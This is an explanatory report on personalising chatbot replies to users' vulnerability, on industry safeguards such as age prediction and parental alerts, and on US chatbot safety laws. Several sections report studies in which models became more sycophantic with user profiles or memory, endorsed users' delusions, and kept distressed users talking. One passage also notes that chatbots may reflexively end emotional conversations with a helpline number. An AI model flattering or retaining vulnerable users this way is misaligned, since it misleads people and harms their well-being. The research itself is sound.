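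Suppose a Korean student tells a chatbot that she has failed an exam. If she hasn't mentioned her parents, a reply about her duty to them is a stereotype. If she has said that she is afraid to tell them, the chatbot should talk about that, as it should with a Norwegian student who said the same. Tailoring is appropriate when it is based on the person's situation or words, rather than only on what people in their group are supposed to be like.

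A chatbot can usually replace an assumption with a question, such as "Is there anyone you're worried about telling?" The drop in exploration is more troubling than the odd vocabulary because a chatbot that asks fewer questions has less chance to find out that it was wrong.

The models' assumptions did not reliably match real groups either. Malik and colleagues compared them with surveys of people's emotions and found only a loose resemblance. For example, the models underestimated anger in accounts from Confucian users. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite other research in which models associated anger with men and distress with women. A chatbot that mistakes a man's despair for anger might suggest ways to calm down when it should ask about suicide.

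### Wrong guesses and group averages

A system that infers users' traits can easily get them wrong, even with a long conversation history. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 US students, who sent an average of 90 messages each. Models inferred the students' political views from these conversations. Claude Sonnet 4's inferences were at least somewhat accurate according to 45% of the students, and GPT-4.1 Mini's according to 71%. Politics may rarely come up in everyday requests, so models may infer other traits better.

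Even a correct guess about someone's group may not fit the individual. The small experiment on emotional replies by Huang, Xu and Hong could not rule out a gender gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. If that gap were real and preferences followed a normal distribution, choosing a style by gender would suit about 58% of people. If the software also guessed gender correctly only 80% of the time, the share would be

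0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.42 ≈ 55%

which is barely better than tossing a coin. Asking people what they want avoids both errors.

A chatbot's inferences about a user are easier to defend when a wrong one would do little harm and a missed sign could do a lot. If it wrongly infers an eating disorder, it can ask one tactful question, which takes the user a few seconds to answer. But a lonely man whom it wrongly classes as an introvert may never find out why it stopped suggesting that he spend time with other people.

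### Sensitive information

The facts that matter most for support are often the ones people hide, such as a diagnosis, past self-harm or violence at home. Privacy is still at risk if a chatbot only guesses these facts, because the company then holds a claim about the person, who may not know it exists and so be unable to correct it. If a teenager shares a tablet with her family, her parents could see a saved note about a possible eating disorder before she is ready to tell them.

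A chatbot can reduce this problem by collecting less information about the user. In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues built a system called RAISE that chooses the questions most likely to make the reply safer and stops when it has enough information. RAISE asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%. Giving models a full profile of ten facts raised scores by 43.2% on average, so RAISE provided up to about three-quarters of that benefit.

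The chatbot could use the answers in the current conversation and then discard them. But if nothing is saved, it won't recognize that someone like the woman with OCD asks about her front door every night. Users could decide for themselves whether they want the chatbot to protect them by noticing such patterns, if that requires a permanent record.

### How a good match can increase agreement

Giving a chatbot a profile of the user can make its replies more relevant, but it can also make the chatbot more agreeable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit agreement when a model should correct or question the user. They tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the simulated user. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage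 points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

A profile of someone else made little difference, so the match between the profile and the user made the replies worse. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

These users were invented, and many of the messages were unrelated to distress. But Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when models gave personal advice using real students' histories. Adding a memory profile increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so a model can use a profile without becoming more sycophantic.

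The way software saves memories may also make chatbots more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems made five models more sycophantic than the full chat history did, and that much of the increase arose when the system extracted the memories. One guess is that short notes omit doubts the user expressed at the time, for example by recording only that her sister "treats her badly."

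Users may not notice the extra agreement. In *What Users Cannot See*, people without clinical training had particular trouble telling when a reply endorsed the user's interpretation of events. Models also endorsed users' interpretations more when users vented than when they asked for advice. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that tailoring has worked. None of these studies measured reliance, but a chatbot that always seems to take someone's side could make friends seem harder to talk to.

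Developers could limit the problem by withholding the user's profile from the model while it assesses whether the user is right, and using the profile only to decide how to phrase the answer. If a man asks whether his whole family despises him, his saved complaints about them should not make the chatbot more likely to answer yes.

### Boundaries with younger and more distressed users

Tailoring could also mean setting firmer limits with users who are more at risk. *Evaluating Persona-Aware Boundary-Setting and Companionship-Reinforcing Behaviour in LLM Companions* (Van der Velden, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested whether two general-purpose models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, do this. The models received 124 messages of the kind people send to companion chatbots, such as confessions of love or loneliness.

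Each message followed one of seven one-sentence user profiles. The profiles each described one detail about the user, who was 14, 18 or 35, spent a moderate amount of time or too much time online, or felt fine or distressed when "disconnected". GPT-4o mini rated eight behaviours in the replies, including keeping the user talking, implying human feelings and suggesting other people to talk to.

Age significantly affected only how often the models directed users to other people, which both did more for the 14-year-old. Users' distress when disconnected changed five of the eight behaviours for Gemini and one for GPT-5.4-mini. The thesis concludes that Gemini became more humanlike and tried harder to keep distressed users talking, which would be the opposite of what they need. However, the results tables give the differences in both models the same label ("Significant: Fine"), and the thesis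 interprets it in opposite directions for the two models, so the direction of Gemini's change is uncertain.

The thesis reports nine significant results from 48 tests, when chance alone would produce about two. Four would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests (a threshold of 0.05/48, or about 0.001), including GPT-5.4-mini's extra referrals for the 14-year-old. Nobody checked the model judge against human ratings, and the word "disconnected" could mean either offline or lonely. The results justify a larger study but are weak evidence about how these models treat vulnerable people.

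### The same answer, scored with and without the user's background

Research on "personalized safety" starts from the idea that the same answer can be safe for one person and dangerous for another. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with common questions about health and money. Professionals wrote profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI model then scored identical answers from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), with or without seeing a profile. The table gives the average scores for health questions.

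| What the judge knew | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 5.08 | 4.98 | 5.06 |
| User had low vulnerability | 5.36 | 5.12 | 5.33 |
| User had medium vulnerability | 4.54 | 4.01 | 4.18 |
| User had high vulnerability | 3.03 | 2.82 | 2.88 |

The same answers scored about two points lower for the most vulnerable users. The judge's instructions allowed it to take off a point for high vulnerability and add one for low, which may explain part of the drop. No clinicians checked the scores. The evidence that scores fall for these users is stronger than the evidence for how far they fall.

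Kempermann and colleagues then added up to five facts about the user to the question and tested the models again. For highly vulnerable people asking about health, the gap shrank to roughly 1.3 or 1.4 points, but the models still did not make full use of the information. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) likewise found that no tested model adequately adapted its safety to the user's profile. Models scored higher on average when the profile was in the user's message than when it was in the hidden system prompt, so a saved profile may protect people less than giving the chatbot the same facts directly.

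Wu, Sun and colleagues instead always gave the judge the user's background, but gave it to the models only some of the time. Six models' average score rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5 when they had the background. A third of the score measures how well the reply fits the user's profile, so some improvement was almost guaranteed.

The researchers also gave models each of ten facts about the user separately. Without any of these facts, the average score was 3.12. Information about the user's mental health raised it to 3.97, their current emotion to 3.90, and any history of self-harm to 3.83. Age raised it to 3.43 and gender to 3.33, the smallest gain of the ten.

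### One request for diet advice

Suppose three people write, "I want to lose some weight before the summer. What should I eat?"

| User | What changes the answer | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Adult athlete | Training load, health and the reason for losing weight | Ask about these, then suggest gradual changes that leave enough energy for training, and mention a sports dietitian |
| 14-year-old | Still growing, and dependent on adults for meals and care | Ask what prompted the question, avoid a weight-loss plan, and suggest talking to a parent or doctor |
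| Person recovering from an eating disorder | Advice to restrict food or track weight could trigger a relapse | Acknowledge the urge, give no diet or weight target, and encourage them to contact their treatment team |

In one case from Kempermann and colleagues, the chatbot did not have the user's profile, which described a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. She asked a similar question without mentioning her illness, and the chatbot gave her a plan that would be sensible for a healthy adult, including advice to eat less and weigh herself regularly. A warning for people with a history of disordered eating came at the end, after the instructions that could harm her. The judge scored the answer 5 out of 7 without her profile, but only 2 or 3 with it.

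If the athlete were an extravert, the chatbot might write more cheerfully, but its diet advice would stay the same. Gender can slightly change an estimate of how much food someone needs, but it doesn't make a diet safe for a 14-year-old or for someone recovering from anorexia. Professionals in the study ranked health as the most important fact for diet advice, age second and gender fifth. A chatbot that treated eating disorders as a girls' problem could also miss a boy who has one.

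### Tailoring to current risk and need

The chatbot in the diet example needs to know what could go wrong for this person now, and what they want help with. SIM-VAIL found that the risk of harm varied with the user's vulnerability, which also supports tailoring support to the person. A chatbot could ask about a health condition before suggesting a diet, or whether someone is alone before suggesting that they call a friend in the next room.

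This does not escape the earlier objections, because a guess about suicide risk can be wrong and is more sensitive than a guess about extraversion. The justification is that it can prevent more harm. Asking about a possible danger is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the danger, *H* is the harm the question could prevent, and *C* is the cost of asking. If 5% of people asking for a diet had an eating disorder, and a bad answer to one of them did 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary question, asking would be worthwhile (0.05 × 100 = 5, compared with a cost of 1). For a trait that changes only the tone, *H* is close to zero.

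A chatbot can also stereotype someone as at risk because of their history. Someone who mentioned depression months ago should not get a helpline number when they ask for a recipe. The chatbot should respond to signs of danger in the current conversation and treat an old diagnosis only as a reason to look more carefully, since the person may have recovered.

### Different reasons for style and protection

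A chatbot can use a person's age to adopt a chattier style with teenagers or to refuse romantic role play with them, but these uses need different justifications. The chattier style is meant to help the user, so the company should show that it does and let people change it. There is little evidence that matching a chatbot's style to someone's traits improves their well-being, so companies have little reason to infer those traits without telling them.

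A protective rule is justified if it prevents serious harm, whether or not the child likes it. A rule against sexual role play with children will be unnecessary for some mature 17-year-olds, but a chatbot cannot reliably judge maturity from a conversation, and wrongly allowing such role play is worse than wrongly refusing it.

A 14-year-old can reasonably choose shorter replies or more jokes, but she should not be able to choose whether the chatbot gives her a strict diet. Researchers should judge a rule that sets such limits for minors by how much harm it prevents, how much useful help it blocks and how many adults it wrongly restricts.

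## What can companies and lawmakers do to reduce the harm?

Companies can train a chatbot to reply better, restrict who uses it and for how long, or alert someone else when a user is in danger. Lawmakers in several US states have started to require some of these measures. Most of the evidence for all these measures comes from tests of chatbots' replies. The clearest benefits for people come from short self-help exercises, which researchers have tested on social media and elsewhere online.

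### Crisis detection and training

In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked well in short conversations but could become less reliable in long ones, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually. But a system that reacts to weaker signs will also interrupt more people who are not at risk.

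Companies can train their models to give safer replies. OpenAI says it defines the kinds of harm, measures them in tests and real conversations, checks the definitions with outside mental health experts and retrains the model. Transluce's comparison of old and new models suggests that developers' safety work has reduced the worst replies, although it can't separate the outside experts' contribution from the effects of other changes. Adding instructions to an existing model is cheaper than retraining it but may not work. In *Lost in Delusion*, telling models how distressed a user was did not stop them from endorsing delusions.

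### Break reminders and time limits

Companies can interrupt long sessions with a reminder to take a break. California's first chatbot law, SB 243, requires them to show one at least every three hours to users they know are minors. The reminder must also state that the chatbot is not human.

Reminders that a chatbot isn't human are simple to add, but users can easily dismiss them. A girl who spends 40 minutes with a chatbot every night instead of calling a friend may be losing touch with people, yet she would never see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use. Schleider and Morris also note that there is no clear evidence that people use chatbots harmfully because they think the chatbot is human, or that reminders make conversations safer.

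Time limits are harder to ignore. Parents can set "Quiet Hours" on a teenager's ChatGPT account, and from July 2027 California will require daily limits for minors by default. But each company can limit only its own chatbots, so a teenager who runs out of time can open another app. A limit could also end a conversation just as someone is starting to talk about self-harm, so companies should keep crisis support available after the time runs out.

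### Age prediction and limits on open-ended chat

Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed users in a separate version of ChatGPT if they say they are 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that this version should not use romantic language, suggest that it has feelings, or lead teenagers to depend on it emotionally. OpenAI has also begun publishing tests of how its models handle subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders with users under 18. These tests measure the models' replies but not what teenagers do afterwards.

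The protections depend on identifying the right users. The software considers the general topics someone discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that the software identifies 90% of them but also misclassifies 5% of adults. Among 1,000 users, the teenage version would contain

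100 × 0.90 = 90 minors and 900 × 0.05 = 45 adults

A third of the users given the version for minors would be adults, and ten minors would still have the adult version. OpenAI could identify more of those ten by lowering the threshold, but it would then misclassify more adults as minors.

Adults can correct the mistake through Persona, an outside company that checks identity. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that Persona may ask for a selfie video or an official ID, and that many users object to giving up more personal data. This could be a particular problem for an adult who has discussed suicidal thoughts and doesn't want to connect their face or legal name to the account.

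If OpenAI's software treats a 15-year-old as an adult, parents cannot fix the mistake themselves. OpenAI says that only the teenager can verify the account's age, and a teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to do so. Teenagers can also borrow an adult's account or switch to a chatbot with weaker checks.

Character.AI went further and ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. Such a ban removes romantic role play and guilt-inducing goodbyes along with all other open-ended chat, but only if the company can tell which users are children. KORA's later test with simulated children suggests that Character.AI can't always tell. A ban also takes the chatbot away from teenagers who confide in nobody else. Replika users grieved when its maker changed their companions, so a company that closes a service to minors should warn them in advance and help them find other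 support.

### Alerts to parents

If a parent and a teenager link their ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI can notify the parent in a few high-risk situations. In August 2026, it said it was adding alerts about eating disorders and would limit what it shared with parents.

An alert can bring in someone who can sit with the teenager, remove dangers from the house or call a doctor. The two school apps that Common Sense Media tested show that alerts can work quickly, but those apps had staff whose job was to respond. A notification on a parent's phone may arrive while the parent is asleep, and some teenagers are distressed because of their parents.

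Alerts to parents may also discourage teenagers from speaking openly. Suppose 100 teenagers would tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they thought it was private, and alerts would reach a helpful parent in 40% of cases. If the prospect of an alert makes 25 of them keep quiet, then 75 disclose their thoughts and 30 get a parent's help (75 × 0.4). The 25 who keep quiet get neither that help nor the chatbot's advice to call a helpline. Nobody knows how many teenagers would stay silent or how much parents would help, so it is unclear whether alerts are better than no alerts.

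Schleider and Morris warn that poorly explained alerts could reduce trust and discourage young people from seeking help later. They think alerts may be useful if companies match them closely to the risk and explain openly to teenagers how the alerts work. A company could tell the teenager before sending an alert, and ask whether it would be safer to alert a different adult.

### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

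Adults can choose the person whom OpenAI would alert. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains the process:

1. The user names one adult in the settings, and that person must accept within a week.
2. If software detects a serious concern about suicide, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact.
3. Trained reviewers read the conversation and decide whether the situation looks serious.
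4. If it does, the contact receives a short message saying that suicide came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in. OpenAI does not share the conversation.

Human review should reduce false alarms, and withholding the transcript protects some of the user's privacy. But strangers at OpenAI may read the conversation, and the warning in the second step gives the user a chance to stop talking or deny the danger. The feature also depends on reviewers having time to read flagged conversations promptly. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

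Few people may know the feature exists. In September 2026 NPR reported that neither its reporter nor her editor, both ChatGPT users, had ever seen a notice about it. A colleague who created a new account didn't see one either. When asked about the feature, ChatGPT's voice mode first suggested that the user was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work by voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

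Adoption matters because each step has to succeed before a contact hears anything. Suppose that 10% of people at risk have chosen a contact, software detects 70% of serious situations and reviewers confirm 80% of those. The contact would then receive a message in

0.10 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 5.6%

of serious situations. Perfect detection and review would raise this only to 10%, whereas persuading half of the people at risk to choose a contact would raise it to 28%. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it would be ideal to offer the feature to everyone before an emergency.

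Psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with members of peer support groups who had lived with suicidal thoughts. They wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they already had people to turn to, and someone who has told only ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts may be the least likely to name a contact. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic, said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and she doubted that a chatbot could overcome that belief.

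### The chatbot as a bridge

Schleider and Morris propose a middle course between refusing to talk and acting as a therapist. When an adolescent expresses hopelessness, panic or isolation, the chatbot would recognise the distress, offer a brief exercise that researchers have already tested, and then direct the adolescent to further support. The exercise would run outside the chatbot conversation, so its content would be predictable.

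Suppose a student types that she ruins everything and always will. The chatbot acknowledges how painful that is and asks whether she is safe. If she is, it offers a ten-minute exercise. She might read how another student got through a similar period, write what she would say to a friend in her position, and choose one small thing to do tomorrow. The exercise would end by showing her whom she could contact. Like Woebot's script, it is the same for everyone, and clinicians can check every line.

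Psychologists call an exercise like this a single-session intervention, because it is meant to help even if the person never returns. Schleider and Morris describe several trials:

- In a randomised test on social media, people who received an exercise with crisis resources became less hopeless than people who received only a standard crisis-line message. They were also more than twice as likely to use the resources.
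- In a large trial of adolescents with raised symptoms of depression, two online exercises reduced those symptoms after three months more than a supportive comparison activity did.
- In a test of 12 exercises for depression among US adults, people generally felt better straight away, but only two of the exercises had features in common with earlier successful ones, and those two improved symptoms over the next four weeks.

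The first result applies to the helpline notices that chatbots already show. Such a notice may satisfy a benchmark or a law, but people were much more likely to act on it when something else helped them first. The adolescent trial is more convincing than a comparison with a waiting list because both groups had something to do.

None of these trials shows that a chatbot would offer the exercise at the right moment, or that a user would accept it mid-conversation. A person in immediate danger needs another human more than a writing task, and some users would see the offer as another way to end the conversation. The proposal's authors also have a stake in it. Morris runs Koko, which OpenAI and Character.AI pay to help support their users' mental health, and both authors worked on some of the research they cite. An independent team could test the idea by randomly assigning distressed users to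 an exercise or the usual referral, then asking a week later how they felt and whether they had contacted anyone.

### What young adults asked for

Some young adults want a chatbot to help them talk to other people. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) interviewed 17 people aged 20 to 25 in the United States who had mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. Each participant chose two of four situations: telling someone about a mental health problem, handling a conflict, learning to manage emotions, and finding or preparing for professional care. They then arranged cards on a digital board to show what the chatbot should do and what people should do.

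For the first situation, participants wanted help working out what to say and how the other person might react. One had already described someone's usual behaviour to an AI and asked how to raise a difficult subject without upsetting that person, and how to leave the conversation if necessary. Participants also wanted material that would help others understand them, such as clearer wording or outside evidence about what they were going through.

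Liu and Ishfaq warn that a chatbot might treat different relationships alike, discourage people from giving support in return, or leave the user to do all the work of repairing a relationship. They conclude that chatbots should help people support one another and become more confident about handling their own emotions.

The study's design encouraged this kind of answer. Participants were told that the user in the first situation was not turning to the chatbot for comfort in place of the other person, and that the chatbot in the second was not there to take sides. They therefore had little reason to ask for a sympathetic companion, which the lonely adults in the ChatLab study often built. The results are still useful for designing a bridge, because they show what people might want from one.

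### Which measures have helped people?

Only some of these measures have results from people, as opposed to simulated conversations.

| Measure | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Training models to respond to crises | Newer models give safer replies to simulated users |
| Telling the model that the user is a child | Safer replies to simulated children |
| Standard helpline message | People used crisis resources less often than when an exercise came with them |
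| Single-session exercise | Less hopelessness, and in some trials less depression weeks or months later |
| Alerts to parents and schools | Quick responses to simulated crises on two school apps |
| Trusted Contact | People in focus groups wanted an option like it |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | No clear link to safer conversations |

A measure without trial results may still work. Testing whether a measure prevents rare emergencies would take a very large number of people, and it would be unreasonable to wait for a trial before stopping a chatbot from encouraging suicide. Trials are more important for measures that could also do harm, such as alerts and time limits.

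### What state laws require

| Law | Who is covered | Main requirements | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | Users of any age | A protocol for suicidal thoughts, and regular reminders that the companion is not human | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users of any age, with extra duties for known minors | A suicide protocol with crisis referrals, and break reminders for minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
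| California's Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Users under 18 | Age checks, risk assessments, crisis support, time limits and audits | Prosecutors can seek penalties, and harmed families can sue |
| Illinois's AI therapy law, in force since August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy in the state | A licensed professional must conduct therapy, and AI may not make therapeutic decisions | The state licensing department can fine up to $10,000 per violation |

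California's SB 243 defines companion chatbots broadly enough that it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika. According to the text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the law applies to any system that gives humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but they don't have to report whether users followed them.

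Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) gives the full text. Companies must determine users' ages or apply the main protections for children to everybody. By default, a child may chat for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support.

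When a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, California law lets chatbot companies either notify a parent whose account is linked, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If a company learns that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) simplifies these rules, reporting that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

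Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Families can sue over some violations, but for emotional harm they must show serious distress.

The law has some gaps. It repeals SB 243's special duties for minors, including the three-hour reminder. California laws usually take effect on 1 January, so those duties may lapse six months before the new limits begin. Independent audits are not required until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Many companies that make companion apps are probably small enough to be exempt, even though companion chatbots did much worse than general-purpose assistants in the tests by Brewster and colleagues.

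Illinois instead restricts who can offer therapy. This stops a company from selling an unsupervised chatbot as a therapist, but it probably doesn't stop anyone from discussing depression with a general-purpose assistant. The law could therefore keep a specialised chatbot with good trial results off the market while people continue to use ChatGPT for the same purpose.

Other states may follow. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) counted nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills. Pennsylvania's House passed one in September 2026, though a senior Republican called it invasive (*House passes kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, Williamsport Sun-Gazette, 2026).

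### Federal bills and regulators

Congress has several competing proposals on children's online safety. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a package by 267 votes to 117. It left out a duty of care that senators considered essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, which address chatbots and addictive design. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

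Two bipartisan Senate bills deal specifically with chatbots. John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June, partly out of concern about children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). In July, Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill that would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children, according to News 12 Westchester's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

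Regulators can act under existing laws. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The orders impose no penalty. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the app had no effective age checks. Australia has used its online safety law to require companion chatbots to check users' ages before exposing them to sexual or self-harm content.

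### Arguments over the rules

OpenAI supported Adam's Law. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) argues that the law protects teenagers while letting them keep useful tools. She also defends chatbots' use of memory, which the law restricts for minors, because it can help a chatbot recognise a worrying pattern. This is reasonable, although memory also seems to make chatbots more sycophantic. The law lets companies keep information needed for a child's safety, which may preserve much of memory's benefit.

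OpenAI has not always supported such rules. Its lobbyists opposed a similar bill backed by Common Sense Media before the two organisations partnered on a ballot measure in January 2026, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Gizmodo reports that a late amendment to Adam's Law narrowed the circumstances in which families can sue, and that it is unclear whether OpenAI had any part in this. Raine's parents nevertheless called the law "a serious and much needed step forward" in the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

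Ambrose, who works for a technology policy think tank, objects to age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. She argues that these measures failed on social media and could cut children off from helpful tools, and that differing state laws would make compliance harder. She prefers parental controls, transparency and narrow safeguards against documented harms. Her argument against bans is stronger than her argument against age verification, because even narrow safeguards for children require identifying which users are children.

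Legal liability could also make chatbots less helpful. A company that fears a lawsuit for "encouraging reliance" may end every emotional conversation with a phone number, even though some users would take that as a rejection. Companies might also hesitate to offer a tested exercise for depression, because Adam's Law requires them to prevent chatbots from trying to treat a child's mental health unless the product is a regulated medical device. Regulators could reduce this risk by stating that sympathetic listening and tested self-help exercises are allowed.

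The law's start date gives researchers a chance to measure its effects. They could survey teenagers in California and in similar states before and after July 2027, then calculate

effect = (change in California) − (change in other states)

for outcomes such as distress, contact with friends and whether teenagers told an adult. Any national trend would affect both groups and cancel out. The comparison would fail if companies introduced the same limits across the country, but a company could still vary the start date at random between states and share the results.
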